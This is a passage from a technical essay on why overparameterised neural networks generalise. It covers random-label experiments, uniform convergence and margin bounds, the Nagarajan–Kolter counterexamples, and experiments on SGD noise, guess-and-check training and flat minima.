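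$$\sqrt{\frac{n\ln 10}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{2}}\approx 1.07$$

This bound is vacuous for any $n$ at which the network can still fit random labels. Counting only the functions that training reaches doesn't make it informative, because even if only one labelling in a thousand were reachable, $\ln|H|$ would fall by just 7 out of about 115,000.

The algorithm was arguably not the same in both runs, because random labels took longer to fit. A bound that grows with the number of training steps could therefore be larger for random labels. Hardt, Recht and Singer had proved a bound of this kind, but Zhang and colleagues note that it allows only a very few passes over the data. Training on the true labels for just as long would also remove the difference in training time. This should do little harm, since Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10.

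A more important restriction is that the network must be large relative to its dataset. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses random labels to measure how much models can store. The models memorised nearly every label in small datasets, and their capacity grew roughly linearly with the number of weights. A model with far more training data than it can store could not fit random labels, so the argument would not apply to it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that many large language models are not overparameterised.

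For some measures, the bound has the same value for both datasets by definition. VC dimension doesn't depend on the data. For two-label problems, Rademacher complexity depends on the images but not on their labels, and the experiment changed only the labels. Bounds based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the whole class therefore can't explain the results. They also can't explain the differences between architectures. All four networks in the table could fit random labels almost perfectly, yet their gaps on true labels ranged from 14 to about 49 points.

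Uniform stability fails to explain deep learning's success for a similar reason. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than a small amount, whatever the dataset. A network that has memorised random labels gives each training image its assigned label, but if that image had been left out of training, the network would have had to guess its label and would have been wrong 90% of the time. A single example can therefore change the loss by a large amount. Because the definition covers all datasets, the training algorithm isn't uniformly stable, even when it is used on photographs with true labels. Weaker definitions that take the actual data into account remain possible, but Zhang and colleagues note that theorists have found them hard to use.

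The experiment could have supported the capacity account. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a small effective class would have kept the gap between training and test error small on random labels too, so training error would have been high along with the unavoidable test error. If the gap could never exceed five points, for instance, a test error of 90% would have meant a training error of at least 85%.

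### Explanations that remain possible

The argument doesn't apply to a bound that depends on something that differs between the two trained networks. One candidate is the margin, which is roughly how far the score for the correct label exceeds the scores for the others, relative to the size of the weights. Two networks with zero training error can have very different margins. Theorists developed margin bounds in the 1990s to explain boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers and often keeps improving where classical theory predicts overfitting. Belkin (2021) observes in *Fit without fear* that the random-label argument doesn't fully rule out such bounds, which can be informative for networks that fit their training data exactly if the labels contain little noise. Some bounds based on the spectral norms of the weight matrices are of this type.

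The random-label experiment also doesn't rule out PAC-Bayes bounds, which start from a preference among functions fixed before training and increase as the trained network departs from it. As Wilson notes, Dziugaite and Roy's bound on MNIST was informative for true labels but vacuous for random ones, which is how a useful measure should behave.

When Zhang and colleagues republished the paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they turned the experiment into a general test. If a proposed measure of generalisation gives the same result on the true data and the randomised data, it can't explain generalisation. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since test error also differs between the two datasets but doesn't explain why a network generalises.

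Stochastic gradient descent fits random labels without much trouble, so whatever makes training easy can't by itself explain why the trained network works on new images.

### Was the result new, and is it about deep networks?

Theorists had known for two decades that large networks overfit less than expected. Belkin cites the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked in 1995 why heavily parameterised networks don't overfit. For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but the test error kept falling as they added more. On smaller training sets, the test error still fell with width when they randomised 5% of the labels.

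Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that something other than network size must control capacity, and suggested that training might implicitly favour weights with a small overall norm. Theorists could therefore still hope that SGD confines networks to a simple class. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes "cautious optimism" in early 2016 that they would work out how networks are simple and derive useful bounds from it. The experiment with fully random labels changed this by showing that SGD can fit noise despite any implicit limit on capacity. A preference for small norms can still be part of the explanation if, for example, random labels force the weights to become larger.

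Wilson objects that generalisation never needed rethinking. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook already contained bounds that vary from function to function, so a large class need not make the bound vacuous for every function in it. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise measure under which these huge networks are simple, and Wilson answers that compressibility is such a measure. He seems to be right that the 2016 paper claimed too much, and the 2021 version omits the sentence about simplicity from its conclusion. But if a network trained on photographs is compressible, one still has to explain why training produced one that is.

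Methods other than deep learning behave the same way. A kernel machine labels a new input using a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, counted the passes over the data that two kinds of kernel machine needed to reach zero training error. On MNIST, Laplacian kernels, whose similarity function has a sharp peak, needed 4 passes for the true labels and 7 for random ones. Gaussian kernels, which are smooth, needed 20 and 873. The two had very similar test errors, so how easily a method fits noise seems to be a poor guide to how well it generalises.

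Experiments with noisy labels also count against some of the bounds that the random-label argument does not exclude. Belkin and colleagues added noise to the labels, trained kernel machines to fit them exactly, and found that the machines still performed well above chance with 80% of the labels corrupted. They proved that, for smooth kernels, the norm of any function that fits noisy labels with a fixed margin on part of the data grows almost exponentially with the number of examples. Most kernel bounds increase with the norm and so become vacuous. Belkin later wrote that this work made margin-type explanations "implausible, if not outright impossible".

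Gaussian processes, a probabilistic relative of kernel machines, gave similar results. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) repeated the partly randomised experiment with a Gaussian process, using two of the CIFAR-10 categories. According to Wilson, the model fitted all the labels, and its performance on new images declined gradually as the share of wrong labels increased.

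Benign interpolation therefore doesn't require depth, since these simpler methods also fit their training data perfectly and generalise. Depth may still affect how well a method generalises. Without regularisation, a Gaussian kernel applied directly to CIFAR-10 pixels had a test error of 46% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, compared with 14% for the small Inception network.

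## When uniform convergence cannot explain generalisation

The random-label experiment rules out bounds that take the same value for every network an architecture can produce. Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained network. If fitting random labels requires larger weights, a bound that grows with the weights can be small for a network trained on true labels and large for one that has memorised random labels.

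Such a bound can still rest on uniform convergence. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the standard method, which divides a huge class into smaller classes of increasing capacity and proves a bound for each. If the failure probability $\delta$ is split among the smaller classes, all the bounds hold at once, though each becomes slightly looser. A function from a low-capacity class then gets a tighter guarantee than one from a high-capacity class.

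### Margins and spectral norms

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind using two main quantities. The first is the margin, defined here as the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The second is the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The product of all the layers' spectral norms limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by one unit. If the margin is large compared with this product, only a large change to the input can change the predicted label.

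Let $s_i$ be the spectral norm of layer $i$'s weight matrix, and $m_i$ the distance of that matrix from a reference matrix, which the theorist must choose before seeing the data. For a network with $L$ layers and the usual rule of replacing negative values with zero, the spectral complexity is

$$R=s_1 s_2\cdots s_L\,\Big[(m_1/s_1)^{2/3}+\dots+(m_L/s_L)^{2/3}\Big]^{3/2}$$

The product of spectral norms comes first, and the bracket grows as the layers move away from their reference matrices. The distance $m_i$ adds up, over the units in a layer, the length of the difference between each unit's incoming weights and their reference values. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every $\gamma>0$ then satisfy

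$$\mathrm{err}_D\le \mathrm{err}_{S,\gamma}+\tilde O\left(\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{S,\gamma}$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, $B$ is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms. The network's width appears only inside a logarithm. Dividing by the margin removes an arbitrary choice of scale. If the reference matrices are zero, doubling the last layer's weights doubles both $R$ and every margin, so the ratio stays the same.

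Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, once with true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error until the gap levelled off, but then kept growing. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. By the same measure, MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 was much easier with true labels than with random ones, so the bound passes the random-label test. However, these comparisons concern only the bound's relative size, and its actual value is too large to guarantee anything for realistic datasets.

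### More data, larger bounds

A bound that is too large could still help to explain generalisation if it rose and fell with the test error. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) examined how such bounds change with the amount of training data. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, stopping each run once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. They then computed the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a closely related bound derived by PAC-Bayes methods. In the table, $n$ is the number of training examples.

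| Network and batch size | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, one example per step | $n^{-0.43}$ | $n^{0.68}$ |
| The same network, 32 examples per step | $n^{-0.44}$ | $n^{-0.23}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.35}$ | $n^{-0.066}$ |

In the first row, doubling the training data lowers the test error by about 26% but raises the bounds by about 60%. The formula has $\sqrt n$ in its denominator, so the bound would fall if the weights stayed the same size. But the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. A bound based on the number of weights is even less informative for a network this large, but it does fall as data accumulate.

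Updating on one example at a time is unusual, and with batches of 32 the bounds do fall as the training set grows, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error. The bounds are also a poor guide to choosing a batch size. With 16,384 training examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

These failures might come from the particular formulas rather than from uniform convergence. For example, a network could have a simple decision boundary but sharp spikes in its scores at the training points. Training margins would then be much larger than test margins, which would inflate any bound based on comparing them. Nagarajan and Kolter found only a limited effect of this sort, since the difference between average training and test margins shrank as $n^{-0.33}$. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization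 in deep learning* (2021), likewise reports no strong evidence that this effect causes the failures.

### A classifier that generalises without uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a learning problem in which every two-sided uniform convergence bound fails. A two-sided bound limits how far the true error can be above or below the training error. The problem needs only a linear classifier, which labels each input $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates.

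Each input has two parts. A few coordinates carry a signal that determines the label, and the other $D$ coordinates are Gaussian noise that has nothing to do with it. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step per example. As a result, the weights on the signal point in the right direction, while the weights on the noise equal the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label:

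$$w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i z_i$$

Take 100 examples and a million noise coordinates, each with variance $1/D$. Every noise vector then has a length very close to 1, and any two are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the signal contributes 0.5 towards the correct label. After multiplying each score by the correct label, so that positive means correct, the scores are:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
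|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 0.5 | $1\pm0.01$ | about 1.5 |
| Fresh example | 0.5 | $0\pm0.01$ | about 0.5 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | $-1\pm0.01$ | about $-0.5$ |

The noise in a fresh example has a random inner product with each of the 100 stored noise vectors. Each inner product has a standard deviation of 0.001, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The classifier would make a mistake only if this sum were off by 50 standard deviations, so it is almost perfect on new data. On a training example, the noise vector's inner product with its own copy in the weights adds 1. Reversing the noise changes this to $-1$, so the classifier gets all 100 altered examples wrong.

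Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. Training on the reversal $S'$ of a training set $S$ would produce a different classifier, which also has almost no true error but misclassifies every example in $S$. Any class that contains the classifiers that training typically produces will include such classifiers. For the training set $S$, the class therefore contains a function with a training error of 1 and a true error near 0, so a bound on the difference between the two errors that holds for every function in the class must be close to 1.

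A uniform convergence bound still fails if it may exclude a small share $\delta$ of possible datasets, because the same datasets must be excluded for every function and each function has its own bad dataset. For a random $S$, the datasets $S$ and $S'$ are each excluded with probability at most $\delta$. The classifier has an unexpectedly large true error with probability at most $\delta$, and it fails to misclassify $S'$ with probability below $\delta$. If $\delta$ is less than 1/4, these four probabilities sum to less than 1, so some $S$ avoids all four events and makes the bound fail.

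In the theorem itself, the signal contributes 4 and each noise coordinate has variance $32/D$, which changes the three typical scores to about 36, 4 and $-28$. For any $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta<1/4$, it requires

$$D\ge 1152\,n\ln\frac{6n}{\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad D\ge 2304\,n\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

The generalisation gap is then at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, but the tightest possible two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. With 100 examples and a million noise coordinates, the conditions hold for $\delta=0.11$ and $\varepsilon=0.03$, so the bound is at least 0.97. The bound remains this large even if the class contains only functions that SGD produces on typical datasets, all of which have a true error of at most $\varepsilon$.

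The construction also reproduces the weight growth seen on MNIST. The length of $w_{\text{noise}}$ grows as $\sqrt n$, which cancels the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator of a standard norm-based bound. The bound therefore stays constant as the number of training examples $n$ increases, provided that $D$ stays large enough.

### Two spheres

The linear problem needs over a thousand times as many noise coordinates as examples, whereas MNIST has far more training images than pixels per image. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore looked for the same effect in an ordinary network with fewer input dimensions than examples. Their inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label indicated which sphere an input came from. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on training sets of 4,096 to 65,536 points.

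The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. The bad dataset came from moving every training point straight out or in to the other sphere and changing its label to match. The new points were again spread uniformly over the spheres, so the dataset was as typical as the original, but the network misclassified essentially all of it. Pictures suggested that this happened because the decision boundary bulged beyond the other sphere near training points, so moving a point across left its predicted label unchanged. Near random points, the boundary usually ran between the spheres.

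Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities around the training data. The simple shape would explain why the networks generalise well, and the irregularities would prevent uniform convergence from explaining it. The evidence for the general claim is limited. When the outer radius was 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified both the test data and the bad dataset perfectly, so the lower bound no longer applied. They also left open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The test is also hard to repeat on photographs, because it needs a transformation that makes the network fail but leaves the distribution exactly the same.

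### One-sided bounds

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that a bound can guarantee good performance just by excluding functions that do well on the training data and badly on new data. The functions that cause the problem in the linear example do badly on the training data and well on new data. Bartlett and Long conclude that the example rules out uniform convergence as a way to prove that a classifier is bad, but not as a way to prove that it is good.

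Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover purely one-sided bounds, but they say that existing techniques bound the difference between training and test error in both directions and are not straightforward to make one-sided. They also show that two standard ways of applying PAC-Bayes bounds to a single network reduce to two-sided uniform convergence. For one of these, the resulting bound in the linear problem is at least about 0.22, which is far above the true error, although a bound of 0.22 would not be vacuous.

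A one-sided bound exists for the linear problem, but it does not explain generalisation. Every function in the restricted class has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$, so its true error cannot exceed its training error by more than $\varepsilon$. This reasoning takes the low true error from a separate argument, whereas a useful one-sided bound would have to establish it.

### Noisy labels

Errors in the labels create a limit that applies to one-sided bounds as well. Let $q$ be the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on new examples. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of images in a two-way task, for instance, $q$ is 10%, because nobody can predict which labels will be wrong. A network that fits its training labels perfectly has a training error of zero, so

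$$\mathrm{err}_D-\mathrm{err}_S\ge q-0=q$$

This holds for 50,000 images and for 50 billion. In the classical account, the gap shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Here the gap cannot fall below $q$, even if the network is as accurate as any classifier can be, so no valid bound on the gap can fall below $q$.

The argument rules out convergence to zero, but not an exact bound. A proof that the gap is at most $q$ would show that the network is optimal. If the labels are almost perfectly predictable, $q$ is close to zero and the argument rules out little. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem has no label noise, so the two arguments cover different cases.

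Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proved that two-sided bounds can fail to meet even the less ambitious target. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a label, with more weights than examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly, and the least-norm method picks the one with the smallest length. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, its squared error on new data approaches $\sigma^2$, the variance of the noise and the lowest possible value. But for any class that contains the learned function with probability above 2/3, the expected two-sided bound exceeds $1.5\sigma^2$ at arbitrarily large $n$.

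### Bounds that depend only on the learned function

Bartlett and Long extended the negative result to one-sided bounds for the same least-norm method. They considered bounds on the excess error (the squared error above the best possible) that depend only on the learned function, the number of examples $n$ and $\delta$, are valid for a broad family of distributions, and do not worsen sharply as data are added. They proved that for any such bound, some well-behaved distributions have excess error of at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability, while for most values of $n$ the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

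The proof compares two sources of data. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution and never repeat, so noise that the method has memorised at one input hardly affects its predictions at new ones. In the second, all inputs come from a fixed pool of $2n$ points. About $1.39n$ random draws cover half the pool on average, or $n$ distinct points. About 35% of the pool is drawn exactly once. At those points the method reproduces a single noisy value, and because future inputs keep landing on them, the excess error stays above a positive constant.

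The least-norm solution depends only on which inputs occur and on the average value at each. After a small adjustment to the noise in the first source, the two sources therefore produce learned functions with exactly the same distribution. A bound that uses only the function and the number of distinct examples has the same values in both cases. It must be large to be valid for the pool, so it is also large for the continuous source, where the method works well. (The condition that more data must not sharply worsen the bound covers the difference between $1.39n$ draws and $n$ distinct points.)

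This theorem is about linear regression, and there are two ways to avoid its conclusion. A bound that also used the training inputs could account for the repeats. Alternatively, the theorist could assume that the inputs have a continuous distribution, which excludes the pool.

Another defence of uniform convergence applies it only to functions that fit the training data perfectly. This excludes the troublesome functions in Nagarajan and Kolter's problem, because a classifier trained on the reversed dataset gets every example in the actual training set wrong. This approach can also handle label noise, because the bound then limits the true error directly and can approach $q$. The classical counting bound for functions without training mistakes already has this form. But Bartlett and Long's theorem applies however one derives the bound, so for noisy least-norm regression, considering only perfect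 fits is not enough without more information about the data.

### Replacing the classifier with a surrogate

Negrea and colleagues defend uniform convergence differently, by applying it to a substitute for the trained classifier. Let $h$ be the trained classifier and $Q$ a surrogate that behaves similarly but retains less detail about the training data. The average gap splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)]=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_D(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_D(Q)-\mathrm{err}_S(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_S(Q)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)]$$

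Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term, the surrogate's own generalisation gap. Other arguments must control the first term, which is the difference in true error between the two classifiers, and the last, which is the surrogate's extra training error.

Their main example for classification resembles the problem with reversed noise. Inputs are strings of bits, labelled by whether they contain more ones or zeros. The learned classifier is correct except on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training example. It almost never errs on new data, but the flipped strings form a dataset as typical as the training set, and the classifier is almost always wrong on them, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

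Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by forgetting the first $k$ bits of every training example and averaging over random replacements. The true error stays the same on average, and the surrogate is rarely wrong on the opposites because the replacement bits seldom match. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, their formula limits the expected gap to about 1.4 percentage points when 20 bits per example are forgotten. Forgetting 30 bits reduces this to about 0.001 points, so only a modest amount of detail about the training set was preventing uniform convergence.

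For least-norm regression, the surrogate is the solution the same method would find if the training values contained no noise. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates under the conditions that make the original method succeed. Adding the other two terms gives a bound on the original method's error that approaches $\sigma^2$, the correct value.

Uniform convergence can therefore help analyse a trained classifier even when it fails for that classifier itself. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which concerns bounds that apply uniform convergence to the trained classifiers themselves. However, the defence lacks a surrogate for a real network. In the bit-string example, one can calculate the classifier's true error without a surrogate, and in the regression example, much of the analysis concerns terms that uniform convergence doesn't cover. Negrea and colleagues note that removing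 label noise may not be possible or useful in other problems. The method also becomes circular if the surrogate discards too much information about the data. If it retains none, the formula restates the gap it was meant to bound.

### Tight bounds need assumptions

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues asked in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) whether any bound could be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Their first theorem concerns bounds that depend on the training set, the learned function and the model class, but not on the algorithm. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, every such bound is off by at least about 1/8 for nearly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that they consider.

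Very different algorithms can produce the same function. Take $d$ points that the class shatters, label them at random, and train on $d/2$ of them. One algorithm returns a function fixed in advance that happens to match all the labels, so its true error is zero. Another picks at random among the functions that fit the examples and gets half of the unseen points wrong, so its true error is at least about 1/4. Someone who sees only the examples and the resulting function can't tell which algorithm produced it. Any estimate of the true error must therefore be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of the two cases.

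Knowing which algorithm was used helps in estimating its error, but not always enough. For example, a method may be built to favour certain parity functions and output one whenever it fits the data. If the true function is one of them, the method can learn it perfectly. But a favoured parity may also fit examples from some other parity, and the method is then wrong on half of all inputs. The data look the same in both cases, while the true error is 0 in one and 1/2 in the other, so any estimate must be off by at least 1/4 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that, for deterministic methods of this kind with at least six examples and no more examples than input bits, an error estimate is off by this much with a probability of about a third on some distribution. More generally, they prove that learning some functions well makes a method's error harder to estimate across all distributions.

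Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that one might not care about uniform tightness. An explanation of image recognition needs a bound that is tight for SGD on photographs, but the bound can be loose for parities or for an algorithm that happens to favour the right function. The theorems allow such a bound. But if its premises don't restrict the distribution or the algorithm, they can't guarantee that it is tight for photographs, and one would have to check by comparing it with the measured test error. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend that every new bound for overparameterised models state the distributions on which it is meant to be tight, or what it assumes about the training algorithm.

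## Experiments that test single causes of generalisation

A bound that makes assumptions about the training algorithm has to be based on the property of training that leads to good functions. Popular candidates are the noise in SGD, gradient descent itself, flat minima, small weights and large margins. Researchers can remove the noise, or replace gradient descent, and see whether networks still generalise. Flatness, weight norms and margins are properties of a trained network, so researchers mostly measure them in many networks and check whether they correlate with test error.

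A factor is necessary if networks can't generalise well without it, sufficient if they always generalise well with it, and irrelevant if changing it makes no difference. If a network keeps most of its accuracy without a factor, that shows only that the factor isn't necessary, and it may still matter. For example, Zhang and colleagues showed that regularisation isn't necessary for generalisation on CIFAR-10, although it did lower the test error.

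### The noise in SGD

Each step of SGD uses a small random batch, so its direction differs randomly from the downhill direction for the whole training set. Many researchers believed that this noise steers training towards solutions that generalise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed the noise by training ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in every step. In the table, each full-batch row below the second keeps the changes from the row above it.

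| Training method | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 128 images per batch | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty on batch gradients, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the apparent benefit of noise came from better optimisation. In the top two rows, full-batch training scores 20 percentage points below SGD, but the full-batch run took only 300 steps, because each pass over the data is a single step. Longer training and the limit on the gradient, which prevents very large steps, recovered 18 of the 20 points and brought the training loss close to SGD's.

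The penalty came from earlier mathematical work on SGD. With learning rate $\eta$ and $m$ batches, SGD behaves approximately like gradient descent without noise on a modified loss:

$$L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_j(w)\|^2$$

Here $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$. At a minimum of the ordinary loss, the gradients of the batches cancel out, but each can still be large. The extra term favours weights at which every batch has a small gradient, so the network suits each part of the training data and not just the average. Adding the same penalty to SGD hardly changed its accuracy (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already has this effect.

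Random data augmentation still added noise, so Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD.

So noise isn't necessary on CIFAR-10, but it is still relevant, because the penalty was added to replace one of its effects. Some kinds of noise also aren't sufficient. When Geiping and colleagues added simple random noise to the gradients of the 300-step run, accuracy fell to 61% with one type and rose only to 79% with another.

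### Gradient descent itself

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, replaced gradient descent with a guess-and-check method, which draws all the weights at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network labels every training example correctly.

Sampling networks at random until one fits the training images is feasible only for tiny tasks. A function that labelled images at random would get 32 two-way labels right about once in 4.3 billion tries, and the number of networks that must be sampled also rises exponentially with the number of images. Chiang and colleagues therefore used two categories from MNIST or CIFAR-10, between 2 and 32 training images, and LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights. LeNet could fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so a perfect fit did not guarantee any generalisation.

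They reported that guess-and-check did about as well as SGD, and proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't. However, they compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights to a standard size. They acknowledge in their slides that without this restriction SGD "would perform much much better".

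Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similar accuracy of SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Such weights produce extreme scores, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD practically stops. From these weights, with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images, and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. From standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't affect which label scores highest.

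Networks found by guess-and-check scored well above the 50% expected by chance, so some generalisation is possible without gradient descent. But they made more than four times as many mistakes as SGD with suitable starting weights. SGD isn't sufficient for good generalisation either, since with the wrong starting weights it did hardly better than guessing. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network improved SGD's results but mostly left those of guess-and-check unchanged. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and did not help SGD.

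Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to ten categories and 600 training images. Their networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Instead of waiting for lucky guesses, they used an algorithm from statistical physics that moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It favours combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited, and from this it estimates how many networks have each combination. The longest run took 645 hours. The table gives test accuracies for their base network. (Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.)

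| Training images | Typical random fit | Full-batch gradient training | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues found that gradient training's lead over random fits was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures they tried. They conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The ratio of mistakes, however, changed in different directions on the two datasets. On MNIST, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch training with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to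 1.4.

Pakman and colleagues also describe work by Yang and colleagues (2026) on larger datasets. In many of the models studied, the most common networks with low training loss generalised as well as carefully tuned SGD or better, though in one example this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. Neither result settles the question for networks as large as those used in practice.

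There are now proofs that generalisation needs gradient descent in some cases and not in others. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices must reconstruct an unknown matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. They proved that as the weight matrices get wider, random weights that fit the measurements generalise worse, until they are no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. This happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are nearly independent, so a product that fits some measurements is no more likely to fit others. Gradient descent provably succeeds on such problems, so it is necessary when the matrices are wide. But as the number of matrices grows, random weights that fit the measurements generalise better, until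 they reconstruct the unknown matrix perfectly.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that randomly chosen fits can generalise in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ closely matches the true function. If a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$ has weights chosen at random from those that fit $n$ training examples, it errs on at most a fraction of about $wdWD/n$ of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 and a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, this bound falls below 1 above 300,000 examples, although the large network has about ten million weights. Including the omitted factors would raise the number of examples needed. The guarantee weakens as $W$ grows, so it doesn't conflict with the result for wide matrices. Whether gradient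 descent is necessary seems to depend on the architecture and the amount of data.

### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. One common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Another is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The usual intuition is that flat minima generalise better because new data shift the loss slightly, and a slight shift barely raises the loss at a flat minimum. As Geiping and colleagues recount, Keskar and colleagues found in 2016 that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalisation.

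Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that these measures can change while the function stays the same. Take a network with one hidden unit:

$$f(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,0)$$

Multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the only training example is $x=1$ with the correct output 1, and the loss is the squared error, which is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ for positive $w_1$. Its second derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $2w_2^2$ and $2w_1^2$. The trace of the Hessian is therefore 4 at the minimum where both weights are 1, and about 200 at the minimum where they are 10 and 0.1.

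Dinh and colleagues proved that, in any ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling the weights by a large enough factor makes any minimum with a nonzero Hessian as sharp as one likes. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly the same doesn't help, because rescaling gives every such region infinite volume.

Flatness in these senses isn't necessary for generalisation, since a sharp network can compute the same function as a flat one. It could still matter among the networks that training finds, because SGD may never reach such lopsided weights. One remedy, adaptive sharpness, changes each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, raising both weights by 10% gives a loss of about 0.044 in either version. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) instead defines flatness after removing weight changes that don't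 affect the function, and derives a theoretical link between this flatness and generalisation.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. They scored agreement with the Kendall rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks:

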